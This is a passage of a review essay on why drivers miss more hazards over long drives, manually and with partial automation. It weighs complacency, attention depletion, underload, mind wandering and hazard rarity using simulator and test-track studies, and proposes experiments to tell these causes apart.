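One of the two works is *Monotony of road environment and driver fatigue* (Thiffault and Bergeron, 2003), in which 56 men drove a simulator for two 40-minute periods, once past repetitive scenery and once past more varied scenery. Their driving performance, judged from steering wheel movements, began to worsen early in both drives. They made large steering movements more often on the monotonous road, which Thiffault and Bergeron took as a sign of greater fatigue and lower vigilance.

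The other work is a 2010 paper from Larue's group. Larue, Rakotonirainy and Pettitt (2011) reported in *Driving performance impairments due to hypovigilance on monotonous roads* that both a monotonous road layout and monotonous scenery lowered drivers' vigilance in a simulator, as measured by EEG. Drivers kept their lane less well when their vigilance was low.

The declines are real, and none of the drivers had a Level 2 system to trust. But a driver who wanders a little in the lane may still notice a stopped car. On a straight, empty road, precise steering isn't worth much effort, so some of the extra wandering might be sensible.

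In *Effects of Prolonged Monotonous Driving on Lane Change Performance, Visual Attention* (Sahar, Dirix and colleagues, 2026), sixteen people drove about 107 km along a straight simulated motorway with no other traffic, which took nearly an hour. Their steering became less steady during the drive, and the typical variation in their lane position grew from 27 to 30 centimetres. Before and after the drive, they also did a short task in which roadside signs told them to change lanes, and they did no worse with the signs the second time.

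| Lane-change task | Before the motorway | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lane changes | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Time to first look at a sign | 1.28 s | 0.99 s |
| Time to begin the lane change | 0.91 s | 0.88 s |

Sahar and colleagues think drivers made up for the dull drive by putting more visual attention into the new task. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the lane-change task both before and after the motorway. The signs appeared only once the dull part was over, so drivers had notice that the task had changed, which they wouldn't get before meeting a stopped car on a quiet motorway. They may have become less attentive on the motorway and then alert again when they had something to do, in which case this experiment would have missed the decline.

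Schmidt and colleagues tested drivers during a monotonous three-hour drive on a real road. Participants heard a tone every four to six seconds and pressed a button on their thumb for the higher-pitched ones, which made up a fifth of the tones. Over the drive, the slowest fifth of their responses became slower, but the quickest fifth did not change. The drivers could therefore respond as fast as ever but increasingly often failed to, which looks more like lapses of attention than a general slowing. Their brain responses to the tones also weakened.

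Schmidt and colleagues measured reactions to tones rather than hazards, but they cite a 1978 experiment by Laurell and Lisper in which reaction times to sounds predicted well how quickly drivers braked for unexpected obstacles. From this they infer that their own drivers had become slower to react to traffic. The analysis covered only 16 of the 29 participants. Two of the others had stopped early because of fatigue, and leaving them out probably makes the decline look smaller than it was.

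The closest test of hazard perception without automation involved no driving. In *Hazard Perception Performance and Visual Scanning Behaviours*, Watling and Home showed 32 people in their early twenties an hour of video filmed on real roads. Participants clicked on any road user who seemed likely to cause a collision or near miss. The video contained 31 such moments. Participants took the test once after a normal night's sleep and once after getting up two hours early.

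After a normal night's sleep, participants responded about equally fast in the first 20 minutes and the next 20, then slowed in the last 20. After a short night, they slowed from each period to the next. Watling and Home allowed for the difficulty of each hazard by comparing the response times with those of 58 other drivers who had seen the same hazards in random order, so the slowing can't be due to harder hazards near the end. But they averaged only the hazards that a participant had clicked on, so the results show that detection slowed, but not whether participants missed more hazards.

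The participants also looked at a narrower area of the screen in the last 20 minutes, even after a normal night's sleep. So people sometimes look around less as time goes on even when they have no automation to trust. When drivers in an automated car do the same, researchers need a further reason to call it complacency.

There is good evidence that manual drivers become less alert on long, dull roads and that their slowest reactions get slower. They probably also miss more hazards, but the direct evidence for this is mainly Greenlee's comparison, as Scanlon and colleagues describe it. In Scanlon's experiment, manual drivers responded to hazards as quickly after an hour as at the start. The premise that detection declines in manual driving therefore probably holds for some tasks and not others. The argument does not apply to tasks where detection holds steady, because there is no manual decline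 to explain.

### How much is left for complacency

Suppose all the premises hold, and two groups, one driving manually and one with automation, detect the same share of hazards at the start. During the drive, that share falls by 5 percentage points in the manual group and by 15 in the automated group (both figures are invented). Complacency can't explain the 5-point decline in manual driving. How much of the 15-point decline it explains depends on how strongly the cause of the manual decline affects detection during automated driving.

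The simplest assumption is that the same cause operates equally strongly in both modes. On that assumption, it accounts for 5 of the 15 points and leaves 10 for causes specific to automation. Complacency is one of these, but drivers might also, for example, lose track of the road because they are no longer controlling the car.

Whatever makes manual drivers get worse might not be equally strong under automation, though. If a dull task lowers their alertness, automation could lower it further by making the task duller. If constant steering tires them, automation might remove the cause by steering for them.

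| Strength of the shared cause under automation | Points it explains | Points left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 15 |
| Same as in manual driving | 5 | 10 |
| Twice as strong | 10 | 5 |
| Three times as strong | 15 | 0 |

So complacency might explain all of the decline under automation or none of it, and the four-step argument is consistent with either. We therefore can't subtract the manual decline from the automated one and call the difference complacency, or conclude that complacency does nothing because drivers also get worse without it. The bottom row seems more plausible if boredom causes the manual decline. The top row is harder to believe on a quiet road, where a manual driver has little steering to do and both drivers are watching the same monotonous scene.

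The effects of the causes also need not simply add up. A tired driver, for example, may be more willing to leave things to the car. Suppose that tiredness alone lowers detection by 5 points, complacency alone lowers it by 4, and the combination lowers it by another 6, for a total of 15. Removing complacency would then raise detection by 10 points, leaving only the 5-point effect of tiredness, and removing tiredness would raise it by 11. These gains add up to 21 points, more than the whole decline. In such a case there is no correct percentage of the decline to attribute to complacency, although it is still useful to know how much drivers would improve without it.

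### Telling drivers that the car will miss hazards

Several of the main experiments gave participants little reason to rely on the car for the hazards being tested. In the 2019 follow-up, 60 people watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections and stuck out into their lane. The researchers told them that the automated car could not detect these vehicles. According to Rice University, participants detected at best about 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40-minute drive.

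Mishler and Chen told participants that they were helping to train an automated vehicle, and the horn sounded each time a participant reported a hazard. Although the participants were acting as the car's hazard detector, they missed more hazards as the drive went on.

Neither group had good reason to leave hazards to the car, so complacency is probably not necessary for a decline. This seems to be better evidence against complacency as the main cause than the decline in manual driving is, because it comes from automated driving.

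The argument isn't conclusive, because people don't always act on what they have been told. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers in three test-track experiments supervised a car that drove almost faultlessly for half an hour and then failed to deal with an obstacle. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to act. Under the usual definition this is a borderline case of complacency, because the drivers were watching the road and their mistake was about what the car would do.

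Those drivers had learned from half an hour of experience that the car could cope, whereas the car never dealt with a hazard for Mishler and Chen's participants. Telling people about a limit probably works better when nothing they see contradicts it. Merritt and colleagues also cite research in which people more readily became complacent about reliable systems when nobody had explained why the systems behaved as they did.

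Ordinary owners, by contrast, see the car brake for slower vehicles many times before it fails to. The laboratory decline may therefore have occurred without much complacency, and complacency may add to it among owners.

Newton, the third member of the Texas Tech team, told KTTZ that they had designed the follow-up to find out whether complacency or an overwhelming task caused the decline. They made monitoring harder for some participants by making events more frequent and their locations less predictable. Performance fell more when the task was harder, and Newton concluded that the task's demands were the cause. But a complacent driver should also do worse on the harder version, because someone who glances up only now and then will miss more hazards when their locations are less predictable. The result fits Newton's explanation but doesn't rule out complacency.

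### Changing how reliable the car is

A better test would change what drivers have reason to believe about the car and keep everything else the same. Comparing a reliable car with an unreliable one doesn't do this, because it also changes how many hazards the driver has to catch. If 100 hazards appear, the driver has to catch 10 when the car handles 90% of them and 50 when it handles 50%. The extra work may keep the driver of the unreliable car alert, whatever they think of the car. Showing that driver only 20 hazards would leave both drivers with 10 to catch, but then the reliable car's road would have five times as many hazards as the other.

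Parasuraman and colleagues' approach from 1993 avoids this. One group could drive a car that always handles 80% of hazards, and the other a car that switches between 70% and 90% every ten minutes. With 100 hazards spread evenly over the drive, each driver would have to catch 20. If the drivers of the steady car got worse faster, reliance on the car would be a likely reason.

To check whether variety alone keeps drivers alert, a third group could drive a car whose reliability stays at 80% but whose following distance, or some other harmless feature, changes every ten minutes. If these drivers did as well as the group with changing reliability, the benefit would come from variety rather than distrust.

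In an experiment by DeGuzman (2019), sixteen people learned to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail, and then encountered both predictable and unpredictable failures. DeGuzman tracked their gaze from 30 seconds before each failure until they took over. Before the predictable failures, drivers changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took control sooner.

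So drivers can adjust their checking to what they know about the car, as the complacency explanation requires. But these drivers adjusted it sensibly, watching more closely when the car was about to fail. The experiment doesn't show that they checked too little the rest of the time, or that they checked less as the drive went on.

### Changing what drivers expect

Experimenters can also keep the car the same and vary what they tell drivers about it. They might tell one group that the car detects nearly all hazards and another that it detects none, then give both groups the same drive. If the drivers' own detection of hazards fell more steeply in the first group, the difference would have to come from what they believed. If it fell equally in both, the experimenters would need to ask the drivers what they had believed, because the instructions might not have worked.

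In a presentation, the US road-safety regulator described an experiment along these lines, designed to vary drivers' expectations of a Level 2 car independently of what the car could do (NHTSA, 2018). Normally the two are linked, because owners of more capable cars usually expect more of them. To test the explanation of the decline, though, researchers would need to include hazards throughout the drive.

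### Drivers, passengers and people watching a video

Another approach is to compare people who watch the road without steering, only some of whom are in charge of an automated system. A supervisor in an automated car, a passenger and someone watching a video can all look at the same road and press the same button when they see a hazard.

The video watcher is the cleanest comparison, because a passenger may trust the person at the wheel much as a supervisor trusts the car. The researchers could record what each supervisor sees and show it to a different person as an ordinary film of a road, so that both face the same hazards at the same moments. Suppose that detection falls by 5 points in manual drivers and 15 in supervisors. These are some of the possible results for people watching the video:

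| Fall among video watchers | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Not steering makes no difference, so supervising a machine adds the other 10 |
| 10 points | Watching without steering adds 5, and supervising a machine adds 5 more |
| 15 points | Watching without steering is enough to explain the whole decline |

Even the first result wouldn't prove complacency, since being responsible for a machine might be stressful as well as reassuring. The last result could also be misleading, because video watchers know they can't crash and may try less hard, which could hide an effect of complacency in the supervisors. Paying both groups for each hazard they detect would reduce the difference in effort.

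Mishler and Chen's participants were doing something close to watching a video. Watling and Home's participants were only watching a video, with no automated car to think about. Both groups got worse, so performance on this kind of task can decline when people aren't controlling a car, and even when no automation is involved. It would be unwise to compare the sizes of the two declines, because Watling and Home used more varied and less frequent hazards, about two minutes apart, and measured response speed, while Mishler and Chen's main result was the number of misses.

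### Varying the road in both modes

Another experiment, suggested by the studies of monotonous roads, would help with the problem of the shared cause. Drivers could drive a dull road and a varied one, each in both manual and automated mode. If monotony causes the manual decline, that decline should be smaller on the varied road, as Thiffault and Bergeron's steering results suggest it might be.

Comparing a dull road with a varied one can help show whether the excess decline under automation has the same cause as the decline in manual driving. Suppose that detection on the dull road falls by 5 points in manual driving and 15 under automation, an excess of 10. If the varied road reduces these declines to 2 and 6, both have shrunk by the same proportion, and the most likely explanation is that automation strengthens a cause already present in manual driving. If it reduces them to 2 and 12, the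 excess is still 10 points, and something about automation seems to add to the decline regardless of the scenery. Complacency would then be a stronger candidate, particularly if the excess also depended on what drivers had heard about the car.

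## Too much demand or too little

Psychologists have two main kinds of explanation for the vigilance decrement that don't depend on trust in a machine. One is that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up people's attention. The other is that watching demands so little that people grow drowsy, bored or lost in thought. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) notes that some researchers treat these as rivals, while others think they describe different kinds of fatigue. To replace complacency as the main explanation of missed hazards, either would have to account for both the decline in manual driving and the larger decline under automation.

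### A supply of attention that runs down

Resource depletion is the theory that sustained watching uses up a limited capacity for attention. *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al.* (Fraulini et al., 2017) describes the result as a loss of sensitivity that occurs because people use cognitive resources faster than they can replenish them. Observers with depleted resources still try to find the signal, but they confuse it with harmless events more often.

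Depletion could produce a decline that levels off, as the vigilance decrement usually does. Suppose, as an invented example, that watching the road uses up 1% of a driver's full capacity every minute, and that each minute the driver also recovers a tenth of whatever is missing. A fresh driver has nothing to recover, so capacity falls at first. Recovery speeds up as capacity falls, until at 90% of full capacity the driver recovers as much as they use. If watching uses up 2% a minute instead, capacity settles at 80%.

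| Minutes into the drive | Capacity left, using 1% a minute | Capacity left, using 2% a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% |
| 15 | 92% | 84% |
| 40 | 90% | 80% |

The theory can explain the decline during manual driving, because a manual driver also has to watch for hazards. It can explain the additional decline under automation only if supervising an automated car uses up attention faster than driving does.

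Much of the evidence for depletion comes from outside cars. Mishler and Chen summarise findings that people rate watching tasks as demanding and stressful, and that the decrement tends to be larger when people have to compare what they see with something in memory. Helton and Russell, for example, had people watch for a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. Participants' performance declined more when they also had to remember other material.

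The weak point of this explanation is the term "resources", which Chong and Baldwin complain nobody has clearly defined after decades of research. The brain uses energy at almost the same rate whether a person is resting or working on a task, and local blood flow changes by 5% at most, which counts against the obvious candidate, the brain's fuel. Chong and Baldwin suggest instead that long activity overloads the connections between brain cells, which sleep then restores. That may explain tiredness after a long day, but it is harder to apply to a decline that sets in within 15 minutes and that a short break can relieve. Without a separate measure of resources, researchers have to infer depletion from the decline it is supposed to explain, and critics find the same circularity in complacency.

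### Harder and easier monitoring

Greenlee's 2019 follow-up, described earlier, is also relevant to depletion, because some of the 60 drivers had a faster and less predictable monitoring task than others. If monitoring exhausts drivers, their detection should fall further in that task, but if it bores them, detection should fall less.

The harder task did not improve detection. Newton told KTTZ that it made the decline greater. In their summary of the experiment, Mishler and Chen report only that detection was worse under higher demands, which could mean lower average detection rather than a steeper decline. Either way, boredom alone is a poor explanation, because drivers with more to do should have been less bored.

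The experiment doesn't settle whether complacency plays a role, and it can't explain the excess decline either. All 60 participants had the automation on, so the experiment shows that demanding monitoring is worse than easy monitoring, but it can't show that monitoring demands more than driving.

### Why less work might use more attention

Greenlee's comparison of manual and partially automated driving found that hazard detection fell further under partial automation. If steering, speed control and watching for hazards all drew on one supply of attention, detection should fall further in manual driving, because a manual driver does all three and would use up that supply faster.

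The best reply is that steering also helps a driver pay attention. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, suggest that having to control the car frequently, as in gusty wind, keeps the driver's mind on the task. In an automated car, the driver has to stay focused without that help, which may be more tiring than steering. McWilliams and Ward similarly argue that paying attention to an undemanding task still uses up attention.

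Automation can also add work. According to Young and Stanton in *Attention and automation*, the operator has to watch more, gets less feedback, has more options to choose from and must keep track of what the system is doing. A driver who takes over without knowing what the car was about to do may make inputs that conflict with the car's.

Drivers' own reports count against this reply, because they seldom describe automation as harder than manual driving. In Vasta and Biondi's pooled results, drivers tended to rate automation as slightly less demanding, although their button presses were slightly slower when using it. Defenders of depletion could say that people misjudge their own workload, and the slower presses give them some support. But they would then have to give up one of their main arguments, that people rate watching tasks as hard work.

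The reply also makes the two families of explanation more alike. If attention drains because there is so little on the road to hold it, both explanations begin with a dull task. They differ over whether the driver then runs out of attention while trying to watch or stops devoting as much attention to watching.

### Low arousal

Underload is a state in which a task demands so little that arousal (general alertness) or engagement falls. Psychologists commonly draw the relation between arousal and performance as an upside-down U, with people doing worst when they are drowsy or frantic and best in between. Watching a quiet road provides little stimulation, so the driver's alertness falls and performance worsens.

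This predicts both declines. A manual driver on an empty motorway has little to do and becomes less alert, and a driver whose car also does the steering has even less to do. The decline under automation therefore needs no separate explanation.

Chong and Baldwin describe a possible mechanism in the brain. The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region, releases a chemical that adjusts how widely attention spreads. When the region's background activity is moderate, relevant signals stand out. When it is too high or too low, irrelevant signals compete with relevant ones, and the person starts looking for something more rewarding to do. Other parts of the brain supply the region with estimates of a task's downsides and benefits.

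If that is right, making the task more rewarding should delay the decline, even without rest. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which a game rewarded people for good manual driving. They took longer to feel tired, kept their lane better and had fewer accidents. Points shouldn't restore attention that has run out, although people with some attention left might use more of it to win them. The experiment is therefore evidence that part of the decline in manual driving comes from lack of interest.

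Saxby and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study of manual driving by Matthews and Desmond, in which tired drivers steered worse on straight roads but not on bends. If fatigue had depleted their attention, they should have struggled most on the bends, where they had more to do. But this finding concerns steering, and a driver who neglects the steering on a straight road may still notice a stopped car.

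### Passive fatigue

In *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001), Desmond and Hancock distinguish two ways a task can tire people. Active fatigue comes from continuous adjustment, such as steering and braking in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires a response. They expected passive fatigue to take hours to develop.

Saxby and colleagues produced passive fatigue in well under an hour. In their first study, 108 students sat in a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. Some drove through gusts of wind that forced them to keep correcting the steering, which was meant to cause active fatigue. Others drove normally. The rest sat in a fully automated car and watched two red diamonds on the screen. One would have turned into an arrow if the automation had failed, but this never happened.

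The students in the automated car rated their workload lowest and lost the most engagement, a questionnaire measure that combines energy, interest and concentration. Those who drove normally also became less engaged, but less so. They found the drive more challenging than the automated group did at first, but by 50 minutes both groups rated the challenge about equally low. So underload seems to affect ordinary simulator driving too, even with schools, farms and pedestrians added to keep the scenery interesting.

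In the second study, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions, then drove manually along a straight road. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Those who had been in the automated car took 1.38 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds after normal driving and 1.16 after the gusts. Most people in every group hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car.

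Unfamiliarity with the controls is unlikely to fully explain these drivers' slow reactions, because by then they were holding their lane more steadily than the drivers who had faced the gusts. A more serious limitation is that they had only been watching for a symbol while the car did everything else. Supervising a Level 2 system requires more, including watching for hazards.

The timing doesn't clearly match an excess decline either. Engagement fell more from before to after the drive in the automated group, but Saxby and colleagues found no reliable sign that the gap between the groups widened with longer drives. Much of the gap may have opened in the first ten minutes. They also found that the type of drive affected braking, but they do not report a longer braking delay after 30 minutes of automation than after 10.

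When asked how they had coped, the students in the automated car reported concentrating on the task about as much as those who drove normally, and avoiding it no more. They had lost energy and interest, but by their own account had not decided to leave the task to the car. Although people may not notice or admit that they have stopped trying, these answers fit fatigue better than complacency, if complacency means choosing to relax.

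McWilliams and Ward describe another experiment, with 184 participants and a 35-minute drive, in which drivers were less engaged after the drive than before it, and the drop was larger when they used automation. Underload would produce this pattern. But the drivers could choose whether to use the automation, and those who were already losing interest may have been the ones who switched it on.

### A capacity that shrinks to fit the task

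Young and Stanton propose a different link between underload and missed hazards. In their malleable attentional resources theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands less, whereas most theories treat it as roughly fixed over the course of a task. Supervising an automated car takes little attention, so the driver has little available when the automation fails, while a busy driver might cope with the same failure easily.

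Young and Stanton (2002) tested the idea in a simulator experiment, which they report in *Malleable attentional resources theory*. According to *How low is too low?*, a chapter in their later book, 30 people drove manually, with adaptive cruise control, with automatic lane centring, and with both systems, while also doing a side task. The researchers divided the number of correct answers on the side task by the total time the driver spent looking at it. Drivers with a lower workload gave fewer correct answers per second of looking, and Young and Stanton concluded that their attentional capacity had shrunk.

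A simpler explanation is that a driver who has to steer can spare only quick glances at a side task and must use them efficiently, while a driver whose car steers itself can look for longer. The second driver would then give fewer answers per second of looking, even with the same capacity. The measure shows that people work less efficiently when they are not busy, but not whether they could have sped up in an emergency.

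The theory also doesn't specify how fast capacity shrinks. If it shrinks within a minute of switching the automation on, drivers should detect fewer hazards throughout the drive, but detection should not decline more steeply than in manual driving. If it shrinks gradually over half an hour, the decline should be steeper. The decline in manual driving is harder to explain, since the demands on the driver stay about the same throughout. The theory could account for it only if capacity were still adjusting to an easy road long after the drive began.

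### Wandering minds

Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task. People do it more when a task is easy, perhaps because it usually doesn't hurt their performance, and perhaps to relieve boredom. A driver planning dinner is still looking at the road but has less attention for what is there, which would explain how someone can look at a hazard and miss it.

Körber, Cingel and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of this in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*. Twenty people supervised a partially automated car on a simulated six-lane highway for 42.5 minutes. During the drive they reported more mind wandering, and their blinking and pupil size changed in ways that suggested fatigue. Their reactions to sounds did not slow significantly, although Chong and Baldwin describe a general trend towards slower reactions.

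So drivers can become tired and distracted by their own thoughts, even with little physical work to do, without reacting more slowly. However, the experiment had 20 participants and could easily have missed a modest slowing. It also measured reactions to sounds, and Körber and colleagues leave open how these changes would affect drivers in critical events on the road.

McWilliams and Ward's table of studies lists only automated driving for this experiment, so it shows that mind wandering grows during an automated drive, but not that it grows faster than in a manual one. It would have to grow faster to explain the excess decline. McWilliams and Ward nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that drivers' minds wander more after automated driving than after manual driving.

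*Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance*, a University of Miami study, links more mind wandering to a steeper decline in performance on a laboratory watching task. It doesn't establish which causes which. Mind wandering may make people miss more signals, but people who are already struggling with a dull task may also give up and think about something else.

### Level 2 and Level 3 on a test track

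One way to test whether automation underloads drivers is to vary how much it leaves them to do. At Level 2, drivers must watch the road constantly, but at Level 3 they can stop watching until the car signals them to take over.

Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, compared the two on a test track in Stuttgart. Twenty-three people with no experience of automated vehicles each took three 17-minute rides in a prototype Volkswagen Golf, around a two-kilometre loop at no more than 50 km/h. In one ride they drove manually. In another, the researchers told them to supervise the automation constantly and intervene if it failed. In the third, the researchers told them the car would warn them in advance if they needed to take over.

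On a standard questionnaire, participants rated the workload of the Level 3 ride about 11 points lower than that of Level 2 and 14 points lower than that of manual driving. They also felt sleepier in Level 3 than in manual driving, and their brain rhythms were consistent with these reports, showing more alpha activity and less theta. There was no reliable difference between Level 2 and manual driving in workload, sleepiness or either rhythm.

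These results fit poorly with a simple version of underload. Participants did no steering in either automated ride, yet only the ride in which they didn't have to watch felt like clearly less work than driving. Supervising the car seems to have added back most of the work that automation removed. This only partly supports the reply in defense of depletion, because supervising took about as much effort as driving, and depletion explains the excess decline only if supervising takes more.

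Seventeen minutes may be too short for Level 2 driving to become boring, and the participants were new to it. The experiment also suggests that complacency and underload could work together, though Figalová and colleagues did not test this. Owners who trust a Level 2 car enough to treat it as a Level 3 car may become as sleepy as the Level 3 passengers were. Trust would then lead to low arousal, which would cause many of the missed hazards.

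### Questions during a dull drive

Giving supervising drivers an extra task should distinguish between the two families of explanations. The task should make drivers miss more hazards if they are short of attention, and fewer if they have too little to do. Mishler and Chen based their experiment on this reasoning.

In the study described earlier, participants watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive, and as the drive went on they missed more of the oncoming cars that crossed the centre line. The researchers had divided them into three groups. One only watched for hazards. Another also heard eight general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The third watched for hazards and heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look for the answers. Each question needed only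 a spoken yes or no, and none coincided with a hazard.

| | General-knowledge questions | Questions about the road |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion predicts | A steeper decline | The steepest decline, because both tasks need the eyes |
| Underload predicts | A shallower decline | The shallowest decline, because they are more engaging |
| Result | A shallower decline | About the same as with no questions |

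Participants who heard general-knowledge questions missed between one and two of the 68 hazards on average (98.0% detected), while those in each of the other two groups missed between three and four (94.5% detected). Their hit rate fell only from the first quarter to the second, while the other groups' hit rates kept falling into the third. The questions did not reliably change how much response times slowed.

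Neither family alone predicted this result, so Mishler and Chen combine them. They suggest that both kinds of question made the drive more engaging, but that the road questions also competed with the hazards for visual attention. This idea comes from multiple resource theory, in which sight and hearing draw on partly separate resources. The competition would then have cancelled out the benefit of engagement, leaving the group that heard road questions no better off than people who heard no questions.

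The account is reasonable, but two opposing effects of unknown size can explain almost any result. The same explanation would have fitted if the road questions had helped or hurt a little. Eight short questions also seem unlikely to use up much visual attention in 45 minutes. Perhaps the participants kept searching the right-hand side of the road, where the answers always appeared, in case another question came. They would then have watched the oncoming cars less closely throughout, without running short of attention.

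A further experiment could separate these possibilities by asking some people questions about the road that they can answer without looking, such as one about a sound, and showing others general-knowledge questions on a screen. If the problem is that questions compete with the road for the driver's eyes, the on-screen questions should no longer help.

### Reading causes from sensitivity and criterion

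Mishler and Chen also use signal detection theory to argue for two causes. Researchers often take a loss of sensitivity as a sign of depletion, because an overloaded observer can no longer tell hazards from harmless events. They take a more cautious criterion as a sign of disengagement, because someone who has lost interest responds less to everything. Sensitivity and the criterion both changed in this experiment. Participants also reported more distress and less engagement on a questionnaire after the experiment than before it.

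Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the first part of this reasoning in 2016. Fraulini and colleagues describe them as arguing that the usual measures of sensitivity are unreliable when false alarms are very rare, as they were in Mishler and Chen's experiment. The worked example at the start also showed that a single cause, such as being lost in thought for one event in ten, could produce both changes without any depletion.

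Expectation could also explain the criterion. Hazards appeared about three times a minute in practice and 1.7 times a minute in the main drive, so participants may have learned to expect fewer. Mishler and Chen reply that all three groups had the same practice, yet the group with general-knowledge questions later became less cautious than the others. That is a good reason to think expectation wasn't the only cause. However, the questions had no reliable effect on how fast sensitivity fell, so the evidence that they relieved disengagement is stronger than the evidence about depletion.

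Scanlon and colleagues report that in Greenlee's comparison of the two modes, the share of hazards detected fell in both, but sensitivity and false alarms got worse only under automation. If the measures are read in this way, they would suggest that disengagement caused the decline in manual driving and depletion caused the extra decline under automation. One would have expected the reverse, since manual driving involves more work. Either supervising is more draining than driving, or the measures don't identify causes as clearly as researchers hope.

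Mishler and Chen's experiment had no manual group, so it can't show whether the questions act on a cause specific to automation. If the questions reduced the decline equally in manual drivers, they would be acting on a cause that both modes share, and the extra decline under automation would remain.

Mishler and Chen cite three simulator studies in which a secondary task improved driving on long manual drives. The tasks were a brief radio conversation every 15 minutes, a quiz and a word game. They also cite a review which found that using a phone made manual drivers worse at detecting hazards. They think tasks help when they are brief and occasional, and do harm when they run continuously and place demands on memory.

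The pace of the watching task may also matter. In laboratory research, psychologists associate losses of sensitivity with event rates of about 24 a minute or more, and a more cautious criterion with slower rates. Mishler and Chen showed 30 cars a minute. Depletion may therefore explain what happens in such experiments better than it explains what happens on an empty motorway at night, where a driver may see nothing that needs judging for minutes at a time.

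### One supply of attention and two uses for it

Thomson, Besner and Smilek offered a way to join the two families in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). In their theory, the total amount of attention stays constant. People's minds drift towards their own thoughts by default, and keeping attention on a task takes control. That control weakens with time, so more and more attention goes to mind wandering. Performance suffers once the task needs more attention than is left.

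The theory combines depletion's idea of a limited supply with underload's idea that people's minds wander. Martínez Pérez and colleagues (2021) call it the current model that best integrates the findings on declining performance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every driver has 100 units of attention and that manual steering uses 15. Mind wandering uses 10 units at first in both manual and partially automated driving, but it grows faster when the driver doesn't have to steer.

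| | Manual, start | Manual, end | Automated, start | Automated, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind wandering | 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Left for hazards | 75 | 55 | 90 | 40 |

If detecting hazards reliably takes 60 units of attention, both drivers do well at the start. By the end, the manual driver is 5 units short and the automated driver is 20 short, so detection has declined in both modes, but more under automation. The driver using automation has more attention to spare than the manual driver at first and less later. A similar crossover may have occurred in Greenlee's comparison, and it could happen even if supervising is no harder than driving.

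The example also helps with results that neither family explains well alone. If hazards took only 35 units to detect, neither driver would run short. That may be why Scanlon's participants still responded correctly about 99% of the time after an hour, despite signs of drowsiness. Each parked car stayed in view for several seconds, which may have made it easy to detect. A harder task takes more units, so drivers run short sooner, as in Greenlee's 2019 experiment. A question about January may bring a wandering mind back to the present without taking much attention.

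But the example works only on the assumption that mind wandering grows faster under automation than in manual driving. The theory makes this plausible, since an easier task leaves more attention free to wander, but it doesn't specify how much of it will. If mind wandering grew equally in both modes, the manual driver, who also has to steer, would have less attention left for hazards and would do worse throughout. The theory also has to explain why control weakens. If control weakens because exerting it uses up a resource, the theory still relies on depletion.

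Scanlon's 2025 experiment offers indirect support. Responses to hazards slowed slightly over the hour under automation but stayed steady in manual driving. The researchers attribute this to manual driving being more engaging, but they did not ask participants what they had been thinking about. A direct test would interrupt drivers at random moments in both modes, ask whether their minds were on the road, and compare the answers with the hazards they had just missed. If mind wandering explains the extra misses under automation, it should increase more in that mode, and those misses should come mostly when drivers say their minds were elsewhere.

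## Rare hazards and the loss of active control

A driver who is neither complacent nor tired could still get worse at dealing with hazards. When hazards are rare, people may want more evidence before they report one, whether they are driving manually or with automation. Automation may add a second problem, because a driver who isn't steering or braking may lose some of the feel for the car's motion that helps make a hazard obvious.

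### Why rarity makes people stricter

Suppose an observer wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of all events are hazards, an ambiguous event is about as likely to be a hazard as not. If only one in 25 is a hazard, the same ambiguous event is probably harmless, and the observer does best to let it pass. In signal detection theory, the best response criterion is:

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln [(harmless events per hazard) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)]

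Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2.5 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. When half the events are hazards, the best c is 0 and the observer misses about 11% of the hazards. When 4% are hazards, there are 24 harmless events for each hazard, the best c is about 1.27, and the observer misses about 51% of the hazards. The higher c still reduces total mistakes, to 2.6% of all events, compared with 10.6% if c had stayed at 0.

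On the road, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 24 times as much, the best c at 4% is 0 again. Rarity would therefore affect drivers much less if they weighed the harm properly, but it isn't clear that they do.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested this with real dashboard-camera footage. Licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported after each one whether it contained a hazard, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Each driver did one session in which hazards were common and another in which they were rare. Sixteen people took part in each of the first four experiments and 32 in the fifth.

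| Experiment | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18% (half of clips) | 40% (4% of clips) |
| No feedback after clips | 24% (half) | 27% (4%) |
| Feedback only after a miss | 16% (half) | 26% (4%) |
| Chance to correct a slip of the finger | 18% (half) | 34% (4%) |
| Hazards rarer in both sessions | 37% (10%) | 57% (1%) |

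In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards were rare. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ did not change significantly. So participants could still tell hazards from harmless scenes, but were more reluctant to report hazards.

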